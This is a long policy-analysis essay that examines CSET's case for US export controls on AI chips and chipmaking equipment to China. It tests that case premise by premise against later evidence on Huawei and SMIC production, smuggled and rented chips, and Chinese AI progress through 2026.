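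Central News Agency's *US investigation* (2026) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who called it "silly" to think the Chinese military would rely on "dozens of used GPUs" and said China had enough domestic chips for all its military needs. Nvidia has an interest in selling to China, but it has a point about scale, since McFaul and Bresnick concede that their documents don't allow them to estimate how many American chips the PLA uses. The records make it very likely that the PLA and institutions close to it have obtained some restricted chips, but they don't show whether the PLA depends on them.

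In the earlier *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick reviewed what CSET describes as dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare, in which Chinese writers discuss technological obstacles to the PLA's progress. Probasco and colleagues note, for example, that Chinese scholars often say military networks are difficult to keep secure. Fedasiuk and colleagues also found that the PLA's lack of combat experience had made it hard to obtain some of the data its weapons need, such as radar signatures of targets.

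These accounts are compatible with the purchase records. Armies ask for things they lack, so one would expect a military worried about its networks to request software that detects intruders. The accounts and the records conflict only if the requests are taken as proof that the PLA has already solved its problems.

A purchase changes the military balance only if several other things also happen. Suppose a PLA unit buys software for recognizing submarines by sonar. The software has to work in noisy water, on submarines it has never recorded. The navy then has to install it widely and train crews to trust it when it is right, and the US Navy must not find a countermeasure. The award notice doesn't show that any of this has happened. Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it remained to be seen how AI would alter the balance, and Probasco and colleagues still had no information in 2026 on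 how well any of the systems performed.

The awards with a stated price in the 2025 study totaled $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. But that total doesn't establish how much the military uses AI, because the public notices omit classified work and software can be cheap. A unit can download an open-weight model from DeepSeek for free, which leaves no purchase record.

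## The argument for controlling exports of AI chips

Four American companies designed nearly all the AI chips that CSET found in the PLA's public contracts from 2020. By then, CSET's researchers were already arguing that such dependence gave the United States and its allies power over China's AI development, though that power might not last. Saif Khan wrote or co-wrote most of the papers making this argument. In *AI Chips* (2020), he and Alexander Mann said they concentrated on hardware because general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms are poor targets for export controls.

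### From design to finished chip

Many of the calculations in AI systems are identical and independent of one another, so an AI chip does them in parallel, often with less precise numbers than an ordinary processor uses. Companies train most AI systems on graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for drawing images.

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) divides production into design, fabrication, and a final stage of assembly, testing and packaging. Designers decide what the chip should do, work out its circuits and convert them into a physical layout. A modern chip has billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, so designers depend on specialized software and often license ready-made blocks of circuitry. They also have to design the chip for a specific factory process. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, designing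 a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them.

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a disc of silicon called a wafer and builds circuits on it in layers. For each layer, machines deposit a film and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate to print the pattern on the coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the film, clean off the remaining coating and flatten the surface for the next layer. A chip may have dozens of layers.

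The last stage is cutting the wafer into separate chips, testing them and putting each in a casing with external connections. It takes more labor and less expertise than the other stages, and China was already good at it in 2019. But Khan and colleagues noted that packaging was becoming harder, because slow connections between processors and memory increasingly limited performance.

The industry names each generation of fabrication technology, called a node, by a length in nanometers (nm). A smaller number means a newer node, which usually fits about twice as many transistors in the same area as the one before.

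### Lithography as a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can deny it to others. Khan and colleagues used the word for inputs required for advanced chip production that only the United States and its allies make, and that China makes badly or not at all.

Lithography is the clearest example. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose 13.5 nm wavelength lets them print very small patterns. Fabs need these machines to mass-produce 5 nm chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each machine has about 100,000 parts. The next best kind, the argon fluoride immersion scanner, can mass-produce chips down to 7 nm, and only ASML and Nikon of Japan make it. China made neither kind in 2019.

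Having the only supplier of a machine doesn't give a country a chokepoint if others can easily build their own. American companies made all the machines that mark wafers with identifying codes, but the world market for these was worth about $500,000 a year, and Khan and colleagues thought China could easily build its own. Lithography machines are much harder to copy.

They estimated market shares for 2019 by where each company had its headquarters:

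| Step (share of the chain's value) | US | Japan | Europe | South Korea | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software (1.5%) | 96% | 3% | 0% | <1% | 0% | <1% |
| Chip design (29.8%) | 47% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 6% | 5% |
| Fabrication tools (14.9%) | 44% | 29% | 23% | 2% | <1% | 1% |
| Fabrication (38.4%) | 33% | 10% | 8% | 22% | 19% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing, packaging (9.6%) | 28% | 7% | 5% | 13% | 29% | 14% |
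| Whole chain | 39% | 14% | 11% | 16% | 12% | 6% |

These averages overstate how strong China was in AI chips. Chinese companies had under 1% of the market for the most powerful type of GPU. TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States had virtually all the capacity for making processors at 10 nm or below.

### What CSET recommended

CSET recommended much stricter controls on the machines than on the chips. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China’s Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to deny China the specialized equipment that advanced fabs need. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* gives the recommendations in two parts:

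- **Equipment:** The United States should work with the Netherlands and Japan to bar exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China.
- **Chips:** The United States should work with South Korea and Taiwan on targeted controls, so that the Chinese government and others can't use advanced chips to harm international security or human rights.

The equipment ban was meant to make the chip controls work. If China can't make advanced chips, it has to buy them, and the sellers can then refuse a weapons laboratory or a surveillance agency while supplying everyone else. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) gives the aim as keeping China dependent on the United States and its allies for advanced chips. The paper combines limits on China's access to key inputs ("protect") with policies to strengthen the supply chain at home and in allied countries ("promote").

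These recommendations do not amount to a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. The US rules of October 2022 went further by restricting exports of such chips to China as a whole.

CSET's own research soon exposed a weakness in the targeted approach. A seller can refuse the PLA only if it knows the PLA is the customer, and the 2020 contracts showed that the PLA usually bought through intermediaries. This was a reason either to enforce the targeted controls much better or to replace them with broader ones.

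### The argument in five premises

CSET's papers don't set the case out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Compute limits what anyone can do in advanced AI.
2. Older chips are not an affordable substitute for new ones.
3. The United States and a few allies hold the key steps in making new ones.
4. China can't replace those steps soon.
5. The gain from denying China these steps is greater than the cost in lost sales and in the spur to Chinese industry.

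The argument needs all five. If older chips were good enough, for instance, ASML's monopoly would hardly matter.

### Premise 1: compute limits advanced AI

Khan (2020), in *Why AI Chips Matter*, started from the same rapid growth in training compute that Buchanan had stressed. Khan put the cost of training DeepMind's leading systems, such as the Go program AlphaGo, at between $5 million and $100 million. Computation made up nearly 30% of OpenAI's costs in 2017.

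CSET's own research provides evidence against the premise. *Is Compute the Binding Constraint on AI Research?*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, reports a CSET survey of more than 500 AI researchers about what their projects used and what held them back. Respondents were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than about access to compute, and academics differed little from people in industry. However, researchers who already used a lot of compute said they needed more.

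Those exceptions matter more for export controls than the average does, because the controls are meant to affect the few organizations that build the largest systems, not the many people who can do good AI research on modest hardware. Researchers also tend to choose projects that suit the computers they have, so a survey may miss projects they never considered. The results are evidence against the claim that compute limits AI research in general, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that it limits the most advanced systems. The argument in the chip papers depends only on the narrower claim.

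Later evidence mostly supports the narrower claim. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that the compute used for a leading training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, and their hardware costs have nearly doubled every year. High spending doesn't prove that the compute is necessary, since companies could be buying more than they need. But in May 2026, CNAS found that chip manufacturing was starting to limit how fast companies could add compute, and expected this to last at least another year.

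China's experience supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. DeepSeek showed in 2025 that better algorithms can make up for some missing hardware. But by late November 2026, Gavekal Technologies was reporting that Chinese developers had recognized they were falling farther behind the leading American laboratories. It described them as constrained in many ways, so chips are probably only part of the explanation.

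### Premise 2: older chips are no affordable substitute

Khan claimed that, over a typical three-year life, state-of-the-art chips were at least 10 times more cost-effective than similar chips made with old technology. He estimated that AI chips had a further advantage of 10 to 1,000 times over ordinary processors, which was relatively uncontroversial. Khan and Mann equated a thousandfold advantage in efficiency with 26 years of ordinary progress, or ten doublings at one every 2.6 years.

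The first comparison depends on a cost model in *AI Chips*, which starts from what TSMC had spent on its fabs. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces the figures for the newer nodes, and the Chinese technology site 雷锋网 (2020), in *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan*, describes the other assumptions. For a 5 nm chip, the calculation goes as follows:

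1. TSMC had invested $16,746 for each 5 nm wafer it could process in a year. Khan and Mann assumed that a year's production used up 25.29% of this, or $4,235.
2. Capital costs had made up about a quarter of TSMC's revenue in the past, so they multiplied by roughly four to get a price of $16,988 per wafer.
3. A wafer yields about 71.4 large GPUs of 610 square millimeters each, so each GPU costs $238 to buy from the fab.
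4. Design adds $108 per chip, and packaging and testing add $80, for a total of $426.

They then priced a chip with the same number of transistors as the 5 nm GPU, 90.7 billion, at older nodes. At the transistor density of Nvidia's 16 nm P100, it would take up nearly six times the area, so a wafer would yield only 12 chips.

| Node | Price per wafer | Chips per wafer (price per wafer ÷ price per chip) | Price per chip |
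|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | 12.0 | $331 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | 21.9 | $274 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | 40.1 | $233 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | 71.4 | $238 |

The 16 nm version costs only 39% more than the 5 nm one, and the 7 nm version is slightly cheaper. So the price of recent chips can't explain the tenfold gap, which comes from electricity and from comparisons with much older nodes. Khan counted everything at 16 nm or below as "state-of-the-art", which in 2020 included technology up to five years old. Buteau, in *Compute Is Not a Commodity*, summarizes a 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu that cites an even larger gap of about 33 times between leading and trailing nodes, including operating costs. Buteau rightly warns that this figure depends on assumptions about electricity prices and how heavily the chips are used.

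*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates that moving from 12 nm to 5 nm cuts a chip's power use to 43% of its previous level, so the older chip uses about 2.3 times as much. If the older chip also costs 1.4 times as much to buy, its total cost should be between 1.4 and 2.3 times as high, depending on electricity's share of the total. A country limited to 12 nm chips would therefore have a real handicap, but a government that subsidizes its chip industry by about $15 billion a year might well accept it.

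Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, also found errors in Khan and Mann's prices. He objected that TSMC writes off equipment over five years and buildings over ten, so the model's 25.29% depreciation rate made no sense. The model also assumed the same profit margin at every node. Jones, whose company sells a competing model, concluded that CSET had priced 90 nm wafers too low and 5 nm wafers too high, though not by a factor of ten. Correcting both prices would make new chips look like a better buy, so his criticism helps CSET's case.

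*Defying Moore* raises a more serious problem, which is that better transistors speed up only part of an AI chip's work. For programs like language models, it assumes that calculation takes 64% of the running time, moving data to and from memory takes 26%, and other delays take 10%. Going from 12 nm to 3 nm could make the calculation 14.5 times faster and shorten the other delays by a factor of about 2.6, but it does nothing for the memory. The overall gain is therefore

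1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9.

Older rules of thumb would have predicted an eightfold gain. The article also presents a specialized 12 nm design that, in its modeling, outperforms Nvidia's 7 nm A100 and 5 nm H100. But turning a simulated design into a chip that companies can buy in quantity, with working software, would take much more work. Nvidia could also use the same design ideas at 3 nm, which would restore most of the gap.

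A country stuck with old chips also falls further behind each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the number of chips in leading systems and the performance of each chip have both grown about 1.6 times a year. A country whose chips stopped improving would need 1.6 times as many each year just to offset the better chips elsewhere, or over ten times as many after five years. Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar has improved at a similar rate. The H100 of 2022 provides 17 times as much per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which is also about 1.6 times a year. But much of that improvement came from design, and China can improve its designs even if its fabs do not advance.

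Chips one generation behind remain useful. IFP found that companies have kept using earlier generations to train their leading models for roughly four years, though they had already paid for those chips, so this doesn't show that they would buy them again. CSET's premise is convincing for chips many years out of date but much weaker for chips one or two nodes behind. A country can still compete with these slightly older chips if it makes enough of them, which is why the volume of Chinese production matters so much for premise 4.

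### Premise 3: a few allied countries hold the key steps

The market shares leave little doubt about this for 2019, but they also show that the United States could do little alone. It had no maker of EUV or immersion scanners, and its most advanced foundries (fabs that make chips for other companies) were at 12 nm. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea would all have to agree to give up sales to support a U.S. policy.

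CNAS (2023) warned that the American strategy was precarious in the long run because chokepoints become vulnerable over time, and urged Washington to persuade partners in Europe and Asia to adopt similar controls. If one supplier keeps selling, China retains its access and the countries that complied lose the business. American companies could also move production abroad. Barbe and Hunt's *Preserving the Chokepoints* (CSET, 2022) examined ways to keep American equipment makers from doing so.

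Concentrated chip production also creates risks for the countries that benefit from it. Nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from TSMC's fabs, most of them in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. A chokepoint there gives the United States leverage over China only as long as Taiwan can keep shipping chips.

The chokepoints have also shifted since CSET mapped them. In 2021 Khan and colleagues thought memory chip design was unlikely to remain a major obstacle for China, because memory is easier to produce than processors and its makers compete mostly on price. That may be right for ordinary memory, but AI chips now depend on high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor very quickly. Epoch AI lists it alongside TSMC and ASML's EUV machines as one of the main limits on supply. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, so the United States and its allies still control this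 step, which CSET's map didn't single out.

### Premise 4: China can't replace them soon

In April 2020 Khan predicted that China might be unable to make state-of-the-art AI chips for ten years or more if the United States and its allies jointly restricted the technology. Khan and Flynn said that without foreign equipment China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain advanced fabs for the foreseeable future.

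Good evidence supported this pessimism about China's chip industry. Chinese chip companies spent $2.6 billion on research and development in 2018, compared with $64.6 billion for the industry worldwide. SMEE, the leading Chinese maker of lithography machines, had reportedly built a 90 nm tool, but even Chinese fabs weren't using it for mass production. SMEE planned to introduce a 28 nm immersion machine by 2021 or 2022, but Khan and colleagues cautioned that getting from a prototype to a reliable production machine can take years. CSET's *China’s Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* likewise expected China to struggle to make its own advanced equipment.

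In 2023, however, Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7 nm chip, the Kirin 9000S. According to the Republic of Agora (2025), a site that republishes policy papers, this happened much sooner than American policymakers had expected.

Huawei's 7 nm chip was less surprising in light of CSET's technical work. In 2021 Khan and colleagues had written that the Dutch ban on EUV exports already kept China from building capacity more advanced than 7 nm, which implies that 7 nm was within reach. Immersion scanners can produce such chips, and since China had none of its own in 2021, Huawei's chip almost certainly depended on imported ones. CSET wanted to withhold that equipment, so the chip isn't a fair test of what China could have done without it.

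The forecast of a decade has a different problem, because Khan's definition of state-of-the-art included 14 nm, a node the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had already reached. *AI Chips*, published the same month, acknowledged that a Chinese company had recently gained a small amount of comparable capacity. The forecast therefore makes sense only if Khan meant producing such chips in quantity, or keeping up as the state of the art advanced.

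China certainly lacked quantity. CSET's 2021 report put SMIC's 14 nm output at 6,000 wafers a month, about 0.2% of world capacity at 16 nm or better. CFR argues that China needs both high-quality AI chips and very large volumes of them. A 7 nm phone chip is good evidence of technical skill, but little evidence of whether China can make AI chips by the million. The premise is therefore more secure if "replace" means matching the allies' output than if it means producing a few advanced chips.

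### Premise 5: the gain exceeds the cost

CSET argued that the cost of controlling exports of chipmaking equipment would be temporary. Equipment makers would lose Chinese customers, and with them the Chinese subsidies that helped pay for the machines. But the world would still need chips, so companies would build new fabs in the United States and allied countries and buy machines for them.

CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* is less optimistic. It finds that the controls have hampered China's chip industry but have also led China to invest more in advanced chips and reduced American companies' share of the market. Those companies need the revenue for research. The American chip industry spent 16.4% of its sales on research and development in 2019. At that rate, every $10 billion in lost sales would mean about $1.6 billion less for research and development.

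This objection is weak for AI chips while they are in short supply. CNAS argued in 2026 that every chip sent to China is one less for American companies, so Nvidia can probably sell elsewhere what it can't sell in China. Equipment makers have a stronger complaint, because a fab canceled in China isn't immediately replaced by one elsewhere. The controls may also spur Chinese industry, but Beijing was already spending tens of billions of dollars on its chip factories when Khan and Flynn wrote. Only the additional effort that the controls provoke should count against them, and nobody can measure that precisely.

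The benefits are at least as hard to estimate. Khan and Flynn expected control of advanced chips to largely preempt China's development and use of many dangerous technologies, including advanced weapons and surveillance tools. But the argument from compute applies best to projects that need enormous numbers of chips, and many of the PLA's purchases are far smaller. One of its laboratories wanted sixteen Nvidia H100s, which a few smugglers could supply. Controls may therefore slow China's leading AI companies more than they slow the military projects that motivated them.

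*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* makes the larger claim that by controlling production, democracies can ensure that technologies such as AI are developed "safely and ethically". Danzig's objection applies here. Keeping chips from China may give American companies more time, but it doesn't make them use that time for safety.

Opponents of chip controls have since made an argument that sounds a lot like CSET's. As CNAS (2025) describes it, Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips also come to depend on CUDA, the software platform Nvidia has refined over nearly two decades, so continued sales keep China's money and expertise in the American ecosystem. CNAS grants that this has some merit. Like Khan and Flynn, these opponents want China to remain a customer, but they value its dependence mainly as a way to hold on to the market, whereas Khan and Flynn wanted democracies to be able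 to cut off dangerous users.

Adamson, Khan and colleagues disagreed with the sellers in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2025). They identified access to large quantities of advanced chips as America's main advantage over China in AI. If they are right, each large sale to China reduces that advantage, whoever the buyer is, and screening out only the dangerous customers does not protect it. That reasoning supports controls on chips for China as a whole, though such controls would sacrifice China's dependence on imported chips, which CSET had originally set out to preserve.

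## What happened after the chip controls took effect

Since October 2022, the US government has tightened its controls on AI chips, loosened them and tightened them again. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, judges chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992.

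### The rules in order

| Date | Change | Main threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License required to send China advanced AI chips, or equipment for advanced fabs | Chips: TPP of 4,800 and data transfer of 600 gigabytes per second. Fabs: processors at 16/14 nm or below |
| October 2023 | Transfer test dropped, weaker chips added | TPP of 4,800, with lower limits for chips that are powerful for their size |
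| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Memory that moves over 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter |
| January 2025 | "AI diffusion" rule: worldwide licensing, quotas for most countries, controls on model weights | Weights: closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| April 2025 | License required for Nvidia's H20 | Set by memory and transfer speed |
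| May 2025 | Trump administration says it won't enforce the diffusion rule | – |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | – |
| December 2025 | Trump approves sales of Nvidia's H200 | TPP below 21,000, under a rule issued in January 2026 |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access, and formal repeal of most of the diffusion rule | TPP of 12,000,000 per data center |

The 2022 rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia lowered the rate at which its A100 and H100 exchange data and sold the altered chips in China, as the Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* describes. BIS closed this gap a year later. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just low enough for a chip of its size to need no license, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Chinese companies were waiting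 to receive more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion.

The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales had to resume so that China would restart shipments of materials that American supply chains needed. On December 8, 2025, the administration also allowed sales of the H200, which CFR calls the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale to China. Its TPP is 15,832, more than three times the 2022 limit.

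The November 2026 rule concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter anywhere in the world now needs a license if it knows its advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is the equivalent of about 760 H100s, and linked data centers count as one. Operators already above it have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American buyers.

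BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary had just accused the Commerce Department of acting late, and President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The strictness of the controls evidently depends on trade talks as well as on judgments about security.

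### How the first rule differed from CSET's advice

The October 2022 rule restricted equipment for advanced fabs, as CSET had recommended, but the United States imposed it without its allies. The equipment controls were therefore incomplete until the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own in 2023. Gaps remained in April 2026, when three members of Congress introduced a bill to tighten the controls and get those two countries to match them, as FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes.

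Under CSET's plan, ordinary Chinese companies could have kept buying foreign chips and would have had little reason to buy worse domestic ones. The broader 2022 rule forced them to look for substitutes, while Chinese fabs could still import many of the machines needed to make those substitutes. The United States had in effect combined strict controls on chips with looser controls on equipment, roughly the reverse of what CSET had proposed.

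### Chinese chipmaking

People who ask whether the controls work may be asking whether they slow Chinese chipmaking, limit the compute available to Chinese organizations, or limit Chinese AI itself. The controls can do one of these without doing another, since a country can import or rent chips it can't make, and clever researchers can do more with fewer chips.

Chinese chipmaking has advanced further than the rules were meant to allow. The 2022 rule was intended to keep China's fabs above 14 nm, but SMIC was soon making a 7 nm phone chip for Huawei. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC used multi-patterning, which splits a complex pattern into several simpler ones and prints them in turn. TSMC had made its early 7 nm chips this way. The extra steps take time, and each adds a chance of error.

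In *Pushing the Limits* (2024), CSET examined what this meant for AI chips. It compared two generations of Huawei's Ascend chip using technical documents for the chips and for more than 20 server products. TSMC had made the first, the Ascend 910 of 2019. In 2020 the Commerce Department barred foreign foundries from making Huawei's chips, so Huawei turned to SMIC for the second, the 910B. On paper, the best 910B performed 400 trillion operations per second, up from 320 trillion. CSET traced the increase of 80 trillion to three changes:

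- Huawei ran the chip at a higher clock speed, which added 40 trillion.
- It gave each processing core a second vector unit, a circuit for some of the calculations in AI training. This added 20 trillion.
- It started counting the vector units' work in its advertised figure, which accounts for the last 20 trillion.

The 910 would have scored 340 trillion under the new way of counting, so the 910B's real improvement was about 18%. Nvidia tripled performance between the A100 and the H100 over a similar period. The 910B had only 20 to 25 active cores, compared with 30 to 32 in the 910. CSET inferred that SMIC was producing too many defective cores or had too little capacity, and that Huawei may have made the chips smaller to get more from each wafer. It concluded that export controls had "almost certainly slowed Huawei's progress".

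That conclusion is well supported, but it is mostly about an earlier rule. Huawei needed two years for the redesign, from the 2020 ban to October 2022, when the 910B first appeared in technical documents. The broad controls on China began that month, so they can't have caused the delay.

Later evidence also makes China's own production look weaker than CSET thought. According to an Epoch AI report on Huawei, a teardown of the next chip, the 910C, revealed processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It estimates that about 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory and only 240,000 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Most of the rest will use a slower type. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output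 could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory controls of December 2024 may therefore be having more effect than the better-known limits on processors.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. CSET's Supply Chain Explorer, an online tool, shows more broadly which countries and companies provide each input to advanced chips, such as etching tools. CSET updated it in 2025 and presented the results to more than 150 policy experts. According to CSET, the update shows where China has improved at making its own chips and where the United States still has a large lead. The tool is more useful for finding the remaining chokepoints than for judging the controls, because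 it can't separate the controls' effects from those of China's subsidies or ordinary progress.

### Chinese compute

The controls have limited how much compute China can produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's will equal 23 million. Huawei's total is under 4% of Nvidia's, a roughly 25-fold difference (Somala and Bye 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*), and would reach only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov 2026) reports that Huawei can't even fill its orders at home.

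Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite pictures to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, estimated how much heat these could remove, and calculated from that how much power the computers could draw. They excluded one zone that had too little cooling for AI chips and estimated that the other buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were inside.

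The estimate for Horinger is the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much computing capacity. Even the top of Horinger's range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Sales figures suggest that the gap between single sites isn't just a result of China spreading its chips over more of them. Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold 907,000 910C and 600,000 910B chips by the end of March 2026. They count a 910C as 0.76 of an H100, and by CSET's figures a 910B is equivalent to about 0.4. Together, those chips would equal about 930,000 H100s, less than Colossus 2 alone.

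*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) is hard to reconcile with this account. James relays a claim that a Chinese AI company has finished a data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. At full power, the site could draw more than three times as much electricity as Horinger. But Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so the part that is running is probably much smaller than a gigawatt.

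### Smuggled and rented chips

China's supply also includes American chips that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never acknowledged this before.

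Huang denied that Nvidia was at fault. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, quotes him as saying he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. That could be true even if many chips were diverted, because it concerns only what Nvidia thought of its customers. He also said Nvidia had developed software that helps locate its chips.

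Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections suggested that the company didn't want it to look inside some of the boxes. Huang still said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation.

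Renting chips differs from smuggling them because the chips never have to enter China. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complains that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Before November 2026, the controls on physical exports generally didn't cover remote use. The new rule does, but it depends on exporters and data centers knowing who their customers' parent companies are, and it is too recent for anyone to know how well it works.

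Huang's testimony establishes that chips are smuggled, but not how many. Smuggling would have to be enormous to close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China made, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Smuggled Nvidia chips could still matter a great deal to a single company or laboratory.

### Chinese AI

It is much harder to tell whether the controls have limited Chinese AI. DeepSeek's R1, whose release led many people to conclude that the controls had failed, is poor evidence of what well-enforced controls would do. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* credits DeepSeek with genuine breakthroughs but also blames the way the United States carried out the early controls. IFP thinks the supercomputer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model probably violated the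 rules. According to CSIS, the controls' success depends on preventing large-scale smuggling and on keeping Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to American chips. By the end of 2026, the United States had not prevented large-scale smuggling. Huawei's chips were good enough to be a real alternative for some tasks, but there were far too few of them.

DeepSeek's experience with Huawei chips suggests the opposite. In 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that using them had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still relied on Western hardware to produce most of its output for users. Huawei has since begun mass-producing the Ascend 950PR, which it designed for the stage when a model reads the user's input, a task that puts less strain on memory. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models.

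Chinese companies are also training on domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses the delivery company Meituan's statement that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. So the controls don't prevent Chinese companies from building large models, but they seem to make it slower and more expensive.

Chinese models have stayed much closer to American ones than a 25-fold difference in chip output would suggest. This may mean that compute matters less than supporters of the controls think, or that Chinese developers are using foreign chips and models to make up the difference. Nobody can observe how good Chinese AI would be without the controls, so the evidence for this third effect will probably always be weaker than the evidence about chips.

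### Disagreement at CSET

CSET researchers have publicly questioned the policy that their center's early work helped to inspire. In *The Limits of the China Chip Ban* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of CSET and the Georgetown professor Charles Kupchan argued that the controls would do little against China's military and would hold back its economy only temporarily.

They argue that most weapons use older, well-tested chips that the rules don't cover, and that the PLA can use stockpiled, smuggled or Chinese chips for the rest. They calculated that 3,500 smuggled H100s, about 0.25% of the number Nvidia expected to ship in 2024, could train a relatively advanced language model in 11 minutes.

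The 11-minute figure can't be right for any such model. Training GPT-3, which was already four years old, took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ such operations per second, so 3,500 of them would need at least 25 hours, and in practice several days. The figure probably comes from an industry speed test that covers a small part of a training run. The argument still holds, since an army can wait a few days, but the error makes a small smuggled cluster seem far more powerful than it is.

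Dohmen and colleagues' economic argument is that a Chinese fab that can't buy the best foreign tools has to buy Chinese ones, so Chinese toolmakers earn more, spend more on research and improve. They expected China to make the equipment for advanced chips "before long" and wanted the US government to use the time until then to invest in new kinds of computing, such as chips that work with light.

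CSET's study of the 910B, from the same year, was more favorable to the controls, though it also found that Huawei was already making the kind of chip the rules were meant to deny to China. In 2025 Dohmen herself told CNBC that China still lagged significantly in chip production because of American and allied controls on equipment. Her statement is consistent with the article, which never denied a short-term effect, but the effect has lasted longer than the article implied. If Epoch AI is right about lithography, it will last until at least 2030.

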